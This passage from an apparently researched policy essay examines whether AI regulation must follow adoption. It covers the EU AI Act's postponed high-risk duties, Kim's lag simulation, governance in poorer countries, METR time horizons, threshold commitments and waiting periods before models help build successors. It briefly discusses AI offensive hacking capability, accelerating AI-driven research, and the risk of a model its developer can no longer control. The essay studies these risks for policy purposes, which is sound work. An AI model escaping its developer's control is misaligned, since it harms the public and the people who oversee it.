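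The two readings are partly about different defenders. The inequality held for the makers of major browsers and operating systems, who had early access, plenty of engineers and, often, automatic updates. It probably failed for many hospitals, utilities and small organisations, which had none of these. The visible harm in 2026 was serious but fell well short of the disaster some had predicted, which supports Lambert's view. However, by early December an open model as capable as Mythos 5 had been available for only a few weeks, too short a time to judge its effects.

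Meanwhile the leaders moved ahead again. Two models completed the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, in which the testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC then published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If open models again follow four to seven months behind, they will reach that level between about April and July 2027. Most industrial operators in the 2024 survey installed updates once a quarter or less, so they would have time for one or two rounds of updates before then.

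## Does regulation have to follow adoption?

Open-weight models now match the leading models' hacking ability within four to seven months, and few legislatures could write, pass and start enforcing a law in that time. For a law to help against a dangerous ability, lawmakers have to write it before the ability spreads, when they know least about it. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

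### The Collingridge dilemma

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) summarise the Collingridge dilemma in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. A government can still change a technology's course early on, but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change.

People draw opposite conclusions from this, and an invented example helps show what they disagree about. Suppose a new use of AI has a 40% chance of being harmful. If the government restricts it now and it proves harmless, the mistake costs $10 million in lost business before the rule is repealed. If the government waits and the use proves harmful, the damage and late correction cost $30 million. The expected cost of restricting now is 0.6 × $10 million = $6 million, and the expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × $30 million = $12 million. With these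 costs, restricting now is cheaper whenever the chance of harm is above 25%.

Someone who prefers to wait may think harm is less likely than that, or that bad rules do more damage because governments seldom repeal them. They may also doubt that an early rule would prevent the harm, since lawmakers can target the wrong thing. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed early rules can lock early assumptions into law, as Nigeria's did when they barred telecom operators from running mobile money.

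Both sides cite the internet. In the 1990s, American policy shielded online companies from much regulation. Supporters of light rules credit this policy with creating electronic commerce, while critics blame it for social media's effects on mental health and democracy.

Waiting also brings knowledge only if somebody collects it. Liu (2026) points out in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that official statistics count industrial robots but not the tasks they take over from workers. A labour ministry could therefore watch the numbers rise for ten years and learn little about how jobs had changed. Liu distinguishes three delays: in seeing an effect, in institutions responding to it, and in help reaching the people affected. These delays often follow one another, but a government can have good data and still respond slowly.

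Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. Early mistakes then do less harm, so it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

### A simulation that favours an early start

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, tried to quantify the value of acting early. The model has two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1, one for the spread of AI and one for how far rules cover it. The "social burden" is the area between the curves while the AI curve is higher.

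Time starts with ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The curve for AI is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.39(t − 1)))

where t is in years. The rate of 1.39 comes from the observation that the computing power used to train leading models doubles every six months. The curve for rules depends on L, the wait before they begin, and D, the time they take to go from 10% to 90% coverage. It reaches 50% at L + D/2. Kim took both numbers from the EU's AI Act, which came into force after 1.67 years and was due to apply generally two years later.

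The first three rows below are Kim's scenarios. The last two put other dates into the same formulas.

| Scenario | L (years) | D (years) | Burden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU timetable as first planned | 1.67 | 2 | 1.51 | |
| Start a year earlier | 0.67 | 2 | 0.54 | −64% |
| Halve the rollout | 1.67 | 1 | 1.05 | −30% |
| Start a year earlier, but the rollout takes four years | 0.67 | 4 | 1.56 | +3% |
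| EU timetable with the main duties postponed to December 2027 | 1.67 | 3.34 | 2.19 | +45% |

Kim concludes that timing matters about twice as much as efficiency. This follows almost directly from the formula for the midpoint, L + D/2. Shortening the wait (L) by a year moves the midpoint by a year, while shortening the rollout (D) by a year moves it by only six months, and the burden is roughly the distance between the two midpoints. Kim points out this two-to-one ratio before running the simulation, so the simulation illustrates the assumption rather than testing it.

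The result also depends on how fast AI spreads. The model bases its AI curve on growth in computing power, which is a poor stand-in for use. The curve reaches 50% a year after ChatGPT's launch and about 72% by August 2024, whereas Microsoft estimates that 15% of working-age people worldwide were using AI in late 2024 and early 2025. Kim describes the assumption as a maximum-pressure case. If AI reached its midpoint five years after ChatGPT instead of one, rules on the EU's original timetable would have stayed ahead of adoption throughout, and the model would show no burden.

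The model's most serious omission is the quality of rules, since it counts good and bad ones alike as coverage. A premature law does no harm in the model, which removes the case for waiting. The model also treats when regulation starts and how quickly it rolls out as independent, so an early start never causes a slow rollout. Kim does say that the percentages illustrate a structure and are not predictions, and recommends a modest first step, such as guidelines, over a long wait for a flawless law. This advice is sensible, but the simulation provides little evidence for it.

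### The EU set duties before the standards were ready

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. According to the law firm CMS (2026), bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest requirements, which cover "high-risk" systems such as those companies use to hire staff or assess credit, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

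Those duties are broad. A high-risk system has to be accurate and secure, for example, but technical standards are supposed to define how accurate and how secure. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law. A company may also show compliance in another way, but then it has to work out for itself what is enough.

The standards were late. According to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the law was final, and wanted them by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the duties were to start. By September 2025 the drafting committee expected to deliver the first ones in the second half of 2026. Nobody had written standards like these before, experts from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and many of the experts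 were new to the work.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work by letting a standard skip its final vote if the public consultation went well (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee would deal with any comments in the next version, so part of the work was only postponed.

Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the European Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which AI systems count as high-risk, and that several member states had still not named an enforcement body.

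An amendment postponing the duties came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were to begin. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. One of the five foundational standards, on quality management, followed on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies can rely on a standard to be presumed compliant only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

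According to the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and late national preparations made the burden heavier than expected. The World Bank also cites pressure from industry and worries about competitiveness, and reports that more than 40 civil society organisations objected to the changes. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay was due to the standards alone.

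None of these explanations is that Europeans had too little experience of AI. In practice, the high-risk duties depended on technical and administrative work that the EU could have started earlier or staffed better. The bans and the rules for general-purpose models began on time without these standards.

Lawmakers did learn some things from experience, though. After "nudification" apps had spread, they used the amendment to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. They also softened a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understood AI, because it had proved a burden for small firms. That duty is a good example of an early rule that lawmakers could easily correct. It is less clear that they needed to see widespread use before banning nudification systems, since people had been making fake sexual images with AI for years before the act passed.

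### Laws in South Korea, Viet Nam and American states

Six economies outside the EU had passed general AI laws by mid-2026. South Korea and Viet Nam both sort AI systems by risk, much as the EU does. South Korea places similar duties on AI in fields such as health and critical infrastructure but doesn't ban any uses. Japan's law has no penalties, and the government relies on naming companies that misbehave.

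| Law | In force | Years after ChatGPT's launch | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1 August 2024 | 1.7 | Bans and general-purpose rules apply; high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California's SB 53, for frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | 3.1 | In force |
| South Korea's AI framework act | 22 January 2026 | 3.1 | In force, with no fines planned for at least the first year |
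| Viet Nam's AI law | 1 March 2026 | 3.2 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, for frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | 4.1 | Passed, not yet in force |

South Korea borrowed much of the design of its AI law from Europe, but its duties for high-risk uses began more than 22 months before the European ones are now due to start. Its experience could therefore show whether such duties work without Europe's standards, though the World Bank found little information on enforcement of any of these laws because they are so new.

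All of these laws came after ChatGPT, so in one sense regulation did follow adoption everywhere. But a chatbot can reach a country in weeks, while hospitals, banks and courts take years to build AI into their decisions. When South Korea passed its law, people were already using AI to write emails, but most hospitals probably hadn't yet built it into their decisions. The word "adoption" in the usual sequence doesn't distinguish between AI's arrival in a country and how deeply it is used there.

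California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. When it took effect, hundreds of millions of people were already using those developers' products, but Anthropic didn't announce Mythos until three months later. Because a law about frontier models also covers future models, it can take effect after one generation is widely used and before the next is released.

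California also shows that a legislature can learn without waiting for a disaster. It held open hearings where companies and civil society groups testified, revised its bills along the way, and passed 13 AI laws in 2025 alone. China has written separate, narrower rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, which makes each rule easier to change but leaves gaps between them.

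### Can poorer countries leapfrog in governance?

Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, argues in GovInsider that poorer countries can't win the race to build AI but can leapfrog in governing it. They have no old identity systems to replace, no domestic AI industry to protect and no rules already shaped by lobbying, so they can design coherent systems from the start. His example is Rwanda, which launched a state-owned payment network built on open-source software in 2025 and is creating a new digital identity system that includes refugees and stateless people.

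This is Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness applied to government. It is plausible for digital infrastructure, where old systems are expensive to replace. It is less convincing for regulation, because a country without old rules often also lacks the officials, courts and budgets needed to apply new ones.

Rwanda is also unusual as the only one of 25 low-income countries to have published a national AI strategy by June 2026, according to the World Bank. More than 80 countries had one, including more than half of high-income countries. South Africa, which is much richer than Rwanda, is not counted because it withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. These counts overstate how much governance exists, since a strategy is a non-binding plan.

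Data protection is a better guide, because poorer countries have been borrowing rules there for longer. Almost all of the 121 economies in one World Bank database have a data protection law, and 43 of them require organisations to tell people when a machine has made a decision about them. Enforcement is much weaker. In a study of 53 economies, every income group fell short of what the World Bank considers the minimum regulators need to implement and enforce such rules, even where the laws were good. In low-income countries, 43% of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries.

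The World Bank uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying another country's best practice without the capacity to enforce it. Copying the EU's AI rules is also risky because the EU found them too hard to apply on time and has since postponed and amended them. A government that copied the 2024 text now has an outdated version.

Besides lacking money, regulators can lack leverage over foreign companies. Italy fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and the company has neither paid nor deleted the data. Nigeria enforced its laws against a much larger company. In 2025 a tribunal there upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaches of consumer and privacy law, and Meta responded that it might leave the country. That kind of threat can leave a regulator in a small market with little bargaining power, even if it enforces the law well.

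Large companies sometimes apply European rules to their products worldwide because running several versions costs too much, so people elsewhere get some protection without their governments doing anything. Regulators can also work together, as the British and Australian authorities did when they investigated Clearview. Neither approach helps much with a local lender's credit-scoring tool, or with harms that European law doesn't cover.

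Borrowing a law is easy, and it may be worth doing if a country adapts the text to what its regulators can handle. But it saves only the time needed to write rules. Claims that a country has leapfrogged in governance would be more convincing if its regulator had investigated and settled cases under a borrowed AI law, but the general AI laws are too recent for that.

### Does the World Bank's order make sense?

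The World Bank suggests that developing countries start with voluntary industry standards, then use existing laws, and then adopt flexible AI rules. More than 800 AI standards are published or in preparation. Technical experts write these standards to prevent harm and can update them faster than a parliament can amend a law.

Europe's experience supports starting work on standards before setting binding duties. It also suggests that voluntary standards may not be enough once those duties apply. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations, had existed since 2023, yet the EU still commissioned its own quality management standard to match its law. Governments can narrow the gap between voluntary standards and legal duties by saying in advance which standards they will recognise. Texas, for example, lets companies use compliance with a voluntary federal framework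 as a defence against liability.

Existing law has produced the clearest results so far:

- Senegal's data protection authority refused a company permission to monitor its staff with facial recognition in 2023.
- Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises, in the same year.
- In January 2026 the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexual images made without consent. It lifted the block five days later, after xAI had added safeguards.

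The Philippine case is especially useful because the EU was dealing with the same harm. The Philippines acted about six months before the EU's amendment came into force, and it didn't need a new law. But a regulator can block a chatbot only because a company runs it, so the same approach wouldn't work on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

These examples also show that the order is looser than it first appears. The World Bank tells governments to use existing laws now rather than wait for voluntary standards to fail, so the first two steps overlap. It also argues that rules can come before adoption and help it along. In its survey of officials, about 43% of respondents in low- and lower-middle-income economies named the lack of policies, frameworks and standards as a constraint on their own government's use of AI. These are officials' perceptions, but they suggest that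 regulation may be one of the complements that adoption needs in public services.

The order works best for ordinary commercial uses of AI, where customers can switch suppliers, harms are reversible and a regulator can step in. It works much less well when the people harmed are not the customers. A company that buys an AI tool can insist that it meets a standard, but the target of a fraudster's emails has no say in which model the fraudster uses. The World Bank itself warns that companies can adopt standards on paper without changing what they do.

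It also fails when the government causes the harm. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidised grain because a government AI system confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and campaigners later found thousands of such errors. The widow was already legally entitled to the food, and a voluntary industry standard would have given her no way to appeal. Rules on what the government may buy would have helped more. American federal agencies have had such rules since 2025, and must assess the effects of high-impact AI, have humans oversee it and let people appeal.

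In countries with weak regulators, the second step may be missing in practice. If the data protection authority can't investigate complaints, a country that follows the advice to rely on existing data protection law is left with only voluntary standards. Such a country would probably gain more from funding one competent regulator than from passing an AI law, and the World Bank's own evidence on budgets suggests the same.

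Speed is the hardest problem for the order. The World Bank's chapter on regulation recommends having safeguards from the start, because harms can spread quickly while benefits take longer to arrive. That advice is hard to reconcile with starting from voluntary standards. The EU's first quality-management standard came into force about 41 months after the Commission requested it, at least five times as long as a new hacking ability takes to reach open models. For harms that spread that fast, a country needs binding powers and trained staff before it knows exactly what it will use them for.

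## Which governance plans still work when the stages overlap or change order?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best case that AI's main effects will take decades to arrive. It compares AI to electricity and the internet. If it is right, diffusion, adaptation and regulation should mostly happen in their usual order, and governments will have time to prepare and to see what AI does before they write rules for it.

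### Why adoption might stay slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a technology from innovation, meaning the products people make with it, and from its diffusion. In an example from the law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. In his World Bank conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by organisations and lawmakers, and argues that something limits the speed of every stage.

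| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Products must be reliable as well as capable | Trials of how much the product helps |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning curves, safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised services | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

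The main historical evidence is the electrification of factories. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine.

Safety slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars have to learn from real roads, but developers can't put many of them there until they are safe, and the technology took decades. Jobs can also remain after machines become good at the work. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan cites projections in which radiology grows for decades, although nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI.

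The original essay also used a survey, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, quotes at length. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour with AI produced about 25% more than one without it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. These figures predate the coding agents of 2026 and are surely too low now, but they fit the pattern of early arrival and shallow use.

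Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments have many chances to intervene, because a model does good or harm only when somebody deploys it. They argue that their case holds even if models improve quickly, because they expect the effects to be slow anyway.

### Could AI remove the obstacles to its own adoption?

The reply is that AI, unlike past technologies, can help people adopt it. A firm without programmers could have AI connect a chatbot to its stock records. Staff would not need to learn much if an AI agent could use the firm's existing software as a new colleague would. If established firms still refused to change, new ones built around AI could take their customers. Firms told the World Bank that they had not adopted AI because of a lack of knowledge and high costs, and better AI could reduce both.

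Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, and should lie there, so better technical design can't overcome them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. An AI agent could write a hospital's new software in a week, but it could not make the hospital's insurer, regulator and doctors' professional body agree to its use. For this reason they give little space to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve it.

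The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time skilled people need for a task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It measures difficulty, not how long an AI works, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours for the best public models by November 2026.

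These tasks are tidier than most work, and software can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can also check the answers. Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

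Measurements inside the AI companies are lower still. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the companies' internal figures with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, using an 80% chance of success. He found that the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure implied about 12 minutes.

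The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an outside assessment by METR, which estimated that the company's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it going further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, though a shortage could still matter later. OpenAI is more guarded in *Research acceleration* (2026), where it wrote that it had built the equivalent of a research intern, but that research has many potential bottlenecks and people still set research priorities.

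AI companies face fewer barriers to adopting AI than most organizations. They have the engineers, they own the models, and their researchers can use them without approval from a hospital regulator or insurer. Criminals also face fewer barriers because they don't care about safety rules, and the autumn attacks of 2026 showed how quickly they pick up cheap tools. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about most of the economy, while two of the most dangerous uses of AI aren't held back by the limits they describe. A government can probably watch ordinary commercial AI and then regulate it, but for AI research and crime it needs a plan that doesn't rely on the stages coming in order.

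### Overlapping the steps, as vaccine makers did

One such plan is to start later steps before earlier ones finish. By doing this in 2020, developers of COVID-19 vaccines got the first one authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. New vaccines had typically taken around ten years, and the previous fastest, for mumps, took about four.

Vaccine companies normally finish one step before they pay for the next, because most candidates fail and each step costs more than the last. Moderna gave its Covid vaccine to the first volunteers in March 2020, while animal tests were still under way. It began its second trial in May and its final one, with 30,000 people, in July, while doctors were still following the earlier volunteers. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the second and third phases in one trial of about 44,000 people. The companies began large-scale production before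 anyone knew whether either vaccine worked, and British and European regulators reviewed results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file.

Overlapping the stages meant spending money on vaccines that might fail. The American government paid Moderna almost $1 billion for development and ordered 100 million doses for another $1.5 billion before the final trial had produced a result. Pfizer paid for its own development and manufacturing, and would receive $1.95 billion for its American order only if regulators authorised the vaccine and it delivered the doses. Merck dropped both of its vaccine candidates in January 2021, and CureVac gave up on its first after a trial found it about 48% effective.

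The companies still ran final trials with placebo groups, and American regulators wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the participants. The companies needed early results on dose and safety before they could start those trials. Researchers already knew from years of work on related coronaviruses which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. The trials also finished sooner because infections were common.

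This was acceptable because the extra risk was financial. A failed candidate cost a government or a company money, but it didn't give millions of people a bad vaccine. Governments can also overlap many steps in AI policy, because the worst result is some wasted work. They can draft technical standards while parliament debates a law, train inspectors before the duties begin, and pay for tests of abilities that no model has yet. The EU overlapped these steps too little, and had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems when the standards were late.

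Releasing a model while safety tests are still running looks similar but shifts the risk to the public. AI developers also have no equivalent of the final vaccine trial, which counts how many people fall ill in each group. Experts disagree about what evidence would show that a model is safe enough.

### Acting on signs instead of dates

London's flood engineers face a different uncertainty, because they know the sea is rising but not how fast. A new barrier takes decades to plan and build. They would waste billions by building for a worst case that never comes, but the city may flood if they build for the average case.

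Britain's Environment Agency dealt with this in its 2012 plan for the Thames Estuary, which considered sea level rises of up to 2.7 metres by 2100. The plan sets out a range of possible routes that all begin with maintaining and raising existing walls. They later diverge towards improving the Thames Barrier, building a new barrier downstream or, for very large rises, building a barrage with locks. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, peak river flow, the condition of the defences and building on the flood plain. Each option stops working beyond a certain limit, so the agency works out the latest safe time to choose the next one by counting back from when that limit would be reached, allowing enough time to put the next option in place.

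In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues turned this kind of planning into a general method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. The approach has already led the agency to change its plan. In a 2023 update, it moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050 and set 2040 as the date for choosing what comes after the present barrier. Whatever it chooses would have to be ready by 2070.

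The plan also shows how signs can mislead. In the winter of 2013–14, the barrier closed 50 times, about as often as engineers think it can close in a year without harming its maintenance. Most of those closures held back the tide so a swollen river could drain, and one wet winter is weak evidence of change in the sea. The agency did not rush to build a new barrier.

AI forecasts are a good reason to tie governance plans to signs of progress rather than dates. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that prediction much too cautious, after METR estimated one model's horizon at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. METR's November figure of 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks, is close to the original prediction. A government that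 had reset its timetable in March would have been reacting partly to noise, so governments also need to interpret signs with some care.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend tying reassessment to observable developments, such as AI finishing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They would match each policy to its own kind of evidence, so security measures should respond to what models can do, while help for workers can wait for changes in jobs and wages.

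### A worked example

Suppose a government wants independent evaluators inside every leading AI company before models can do two weeks of software work. The sign is METR's 50% time horizon and the threshold is 80 hours. The response is to send in the evaluators, which takes nine months if the government still has to pass a law, recruit people and vet them. With a doubling time of d months and a response that takes L months, the government has to start when the horizon reaches

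h = 80 / 2^(L/d)

With a lead time of nine months (L = 9) and a doubling time of 3.6 months (d = 3.6), the government would need to start when the horizon reaches about 14 hours (h). The horizon is already 27 hours, so this government is late. On METR's trend, models would reach 80 hours in about 5.6 months, more than three months before the evaluators arrive.

If the horizon still doubled about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, the government would have to start at 33 hours and would still have some time left. The faster trend therefore requires a much lower trigger, which also arrives sooner. Flood planners have a milder version of this problem. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, a 30-year project has to start when the sea is 15 centimetres below the limit. At 10 millimetres a year, it has to start at 30 centimetres below.

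Preparing the response helps more than improving the forecast. If the government passes the law and vets the evaluators in advance, L might fall to three months. The trigger would then rise to 45 hours, which the trend would reach in two or three months. The government has to pay for these preparations, which are the overlapping part of the plan, before it knows whether it will need them.

### Safety commitments tied to thresholds

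Several AI companies already make promises of this form. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them agreed to define the levels of risk they consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those levels. Typically a company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises particular safeguards once those abilities pass a threshold.

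If stages get shorter, a commitment tied to a capability threshold works better than a rule with a fixed date, because its duties take effect when a model reaches that capability. But the safeguards have to be ready by then. Protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service may take years, and a company that reaches the threshold before it can do so has to stop or break its promise, just when it has the most to lose by stopping.

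Overlap matters because companies use models internally before they sell them. A commitment that applies only at release would miss a model's use in the company's own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would let governments block both internal use and release. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with about the same access as employees.

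The commitments fail if the order reverses and a dangerous ability spreads before any company that made them has it. That would happen if a developer that had made no commitments built the first model to pass a threshold and published its weights.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving governments the power to block models. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects disputed judgement calls whenever they use it, because the science of assessing a model's risks is so weak. He would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. A cap does seem easier to enforce, since officials can measure computing power without having to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

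### A wait before models help build their successors

Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater abilities to improve the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that capabilities must advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

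A wait delays progress by less than its own length, because the company carries on with its older model. If the new model would make research r times as fast, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/r)

With an invented r of 1.5, a 75-day wait delays each generation by 25 days, and the delays add up over several generations. In Lifland's model, which applies the wait to every incremental improvement from January 2027, AI that can do all of the work of AI research arrives a median of about two months later. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives three and a half to five months later.

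Unusually, the plan gets stronger when stages shorten. If companies have to wait 60 days before using each generation of models to help build the next, they can complete at most six cycles a year, however good their models become. With a 90-day wait, the limit is four.

A mandatory waiting period for significantly better models works less well when the stages overlap. If a company trains its models continuously and uses unfinished versions for research, there is no obvious day on which the wait begins. The company could also release many small improvements, none of them significantly better than the last. To be effective, the law would have to measure the total improvement since the last model that completed the waiting period.

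The wait is meant to handle a reversed order, since it already puts the rule before the use. The difficulty is that the law doesn't cover every developer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why a single company can't wait for long on its own. The best Chinese open models are two or three months behind on public tests, so several waits in a row could use up the whole American lead. Some of that loss would be temporary, since followers learn from the leaders and would have less to copy if the leaders waited. Lifland still thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China.

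As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and it delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. In Lifland's model, the 14-day waits delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, and the six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. METR says that one of its time-horizon evaluations typically takes at least a week or two, so 14 days allows about one careful test and leaves little time to act on the result. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow several rounds of testing and repair.

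### Spending on resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, by which they mean the ability to respond to harms that nobody predicted. They distrust plans that try to prevent every harm or keep AI in a few hands, and Narayanan argues that restricting access makes the eventual shock more sudden. His proposals include AI literacy, training for workers, digitised public data, energy infrastructure and a free press. Resilience to hacking means faster software updates, backups that work and staff who know what to do when systems fail.

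The three proposals and the usual practice of regulating after adoption differ in how well they work when the stages change order. "Reversed" here means that serious harm comes before widespread ordinary use.

| Plan | Stages shorten | Stages overlap | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate after adoption | Rules fall further behind | Officials must learn and legislate at once | Fails |
| Threshold commitments | Hold if safeguards are ready | Hold only if they cover internal use | Fail if the ability comes from an uncommitted developer |
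| 60 to 90 day wait | Binds more tightly | Weakens if companies use unfinished models | Works for developers under the law |
| Resilience spending | Past spending still helps; new spending may be late | Competes for the same staff | Works, since victims need not use AI |

Resilience looks like the most robust plan in the table, but it covers fewer dangers. Backups help a hospital survive an attack, but they do nothing about a model that its developer can no longer control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think keeping control will be especially hard. Anyone who disagrees needs a rule that applies inside the AI companies as well.

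### States that cannot do everything at once

All of these designs are more demanding for a government than a sequence of steps. Overlapping steps requires paying for several at once, and watching for signs requires people who understand them. Whittaker and colleagues' "policy stretch" applies fully here. The vaccine programme succeeded for countries that could risk billions on several candidates, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

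Governments can easily share some of the work of spotting warning signs. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute publish many of their results, so a government with two AI specialists can use the same signs as one with two hundred. It can also say in advance that it will follow another regulator's warning about a particular model. But it has to respond itself, because somebody in the country must call the power company, install the updates and answer complaints. A weak state would therefore do better with one or two triggers it can act on than with a long list copied from Britain.

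### Thresholds that nobody sees

A threshold is useless if nobody notices when it is crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an unusually thorough attempt to check, but the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't verify much of the conclusion. Even for public models, the measurements have gaps. In May, METR had no time-horizon estimate for several recent models, and it considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had.

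*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the worked example, an error of that size moves the date of the threshold by more than four months. The 33-fold gap in Naam's comparison would move it by at least a year and a half. Most of the disagreement about whether a government is late is therefore about which tasks it thinks matter.

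The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can move a model through that whole range, so a threshold placed there would give almost no warning. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises more steadily with task length.

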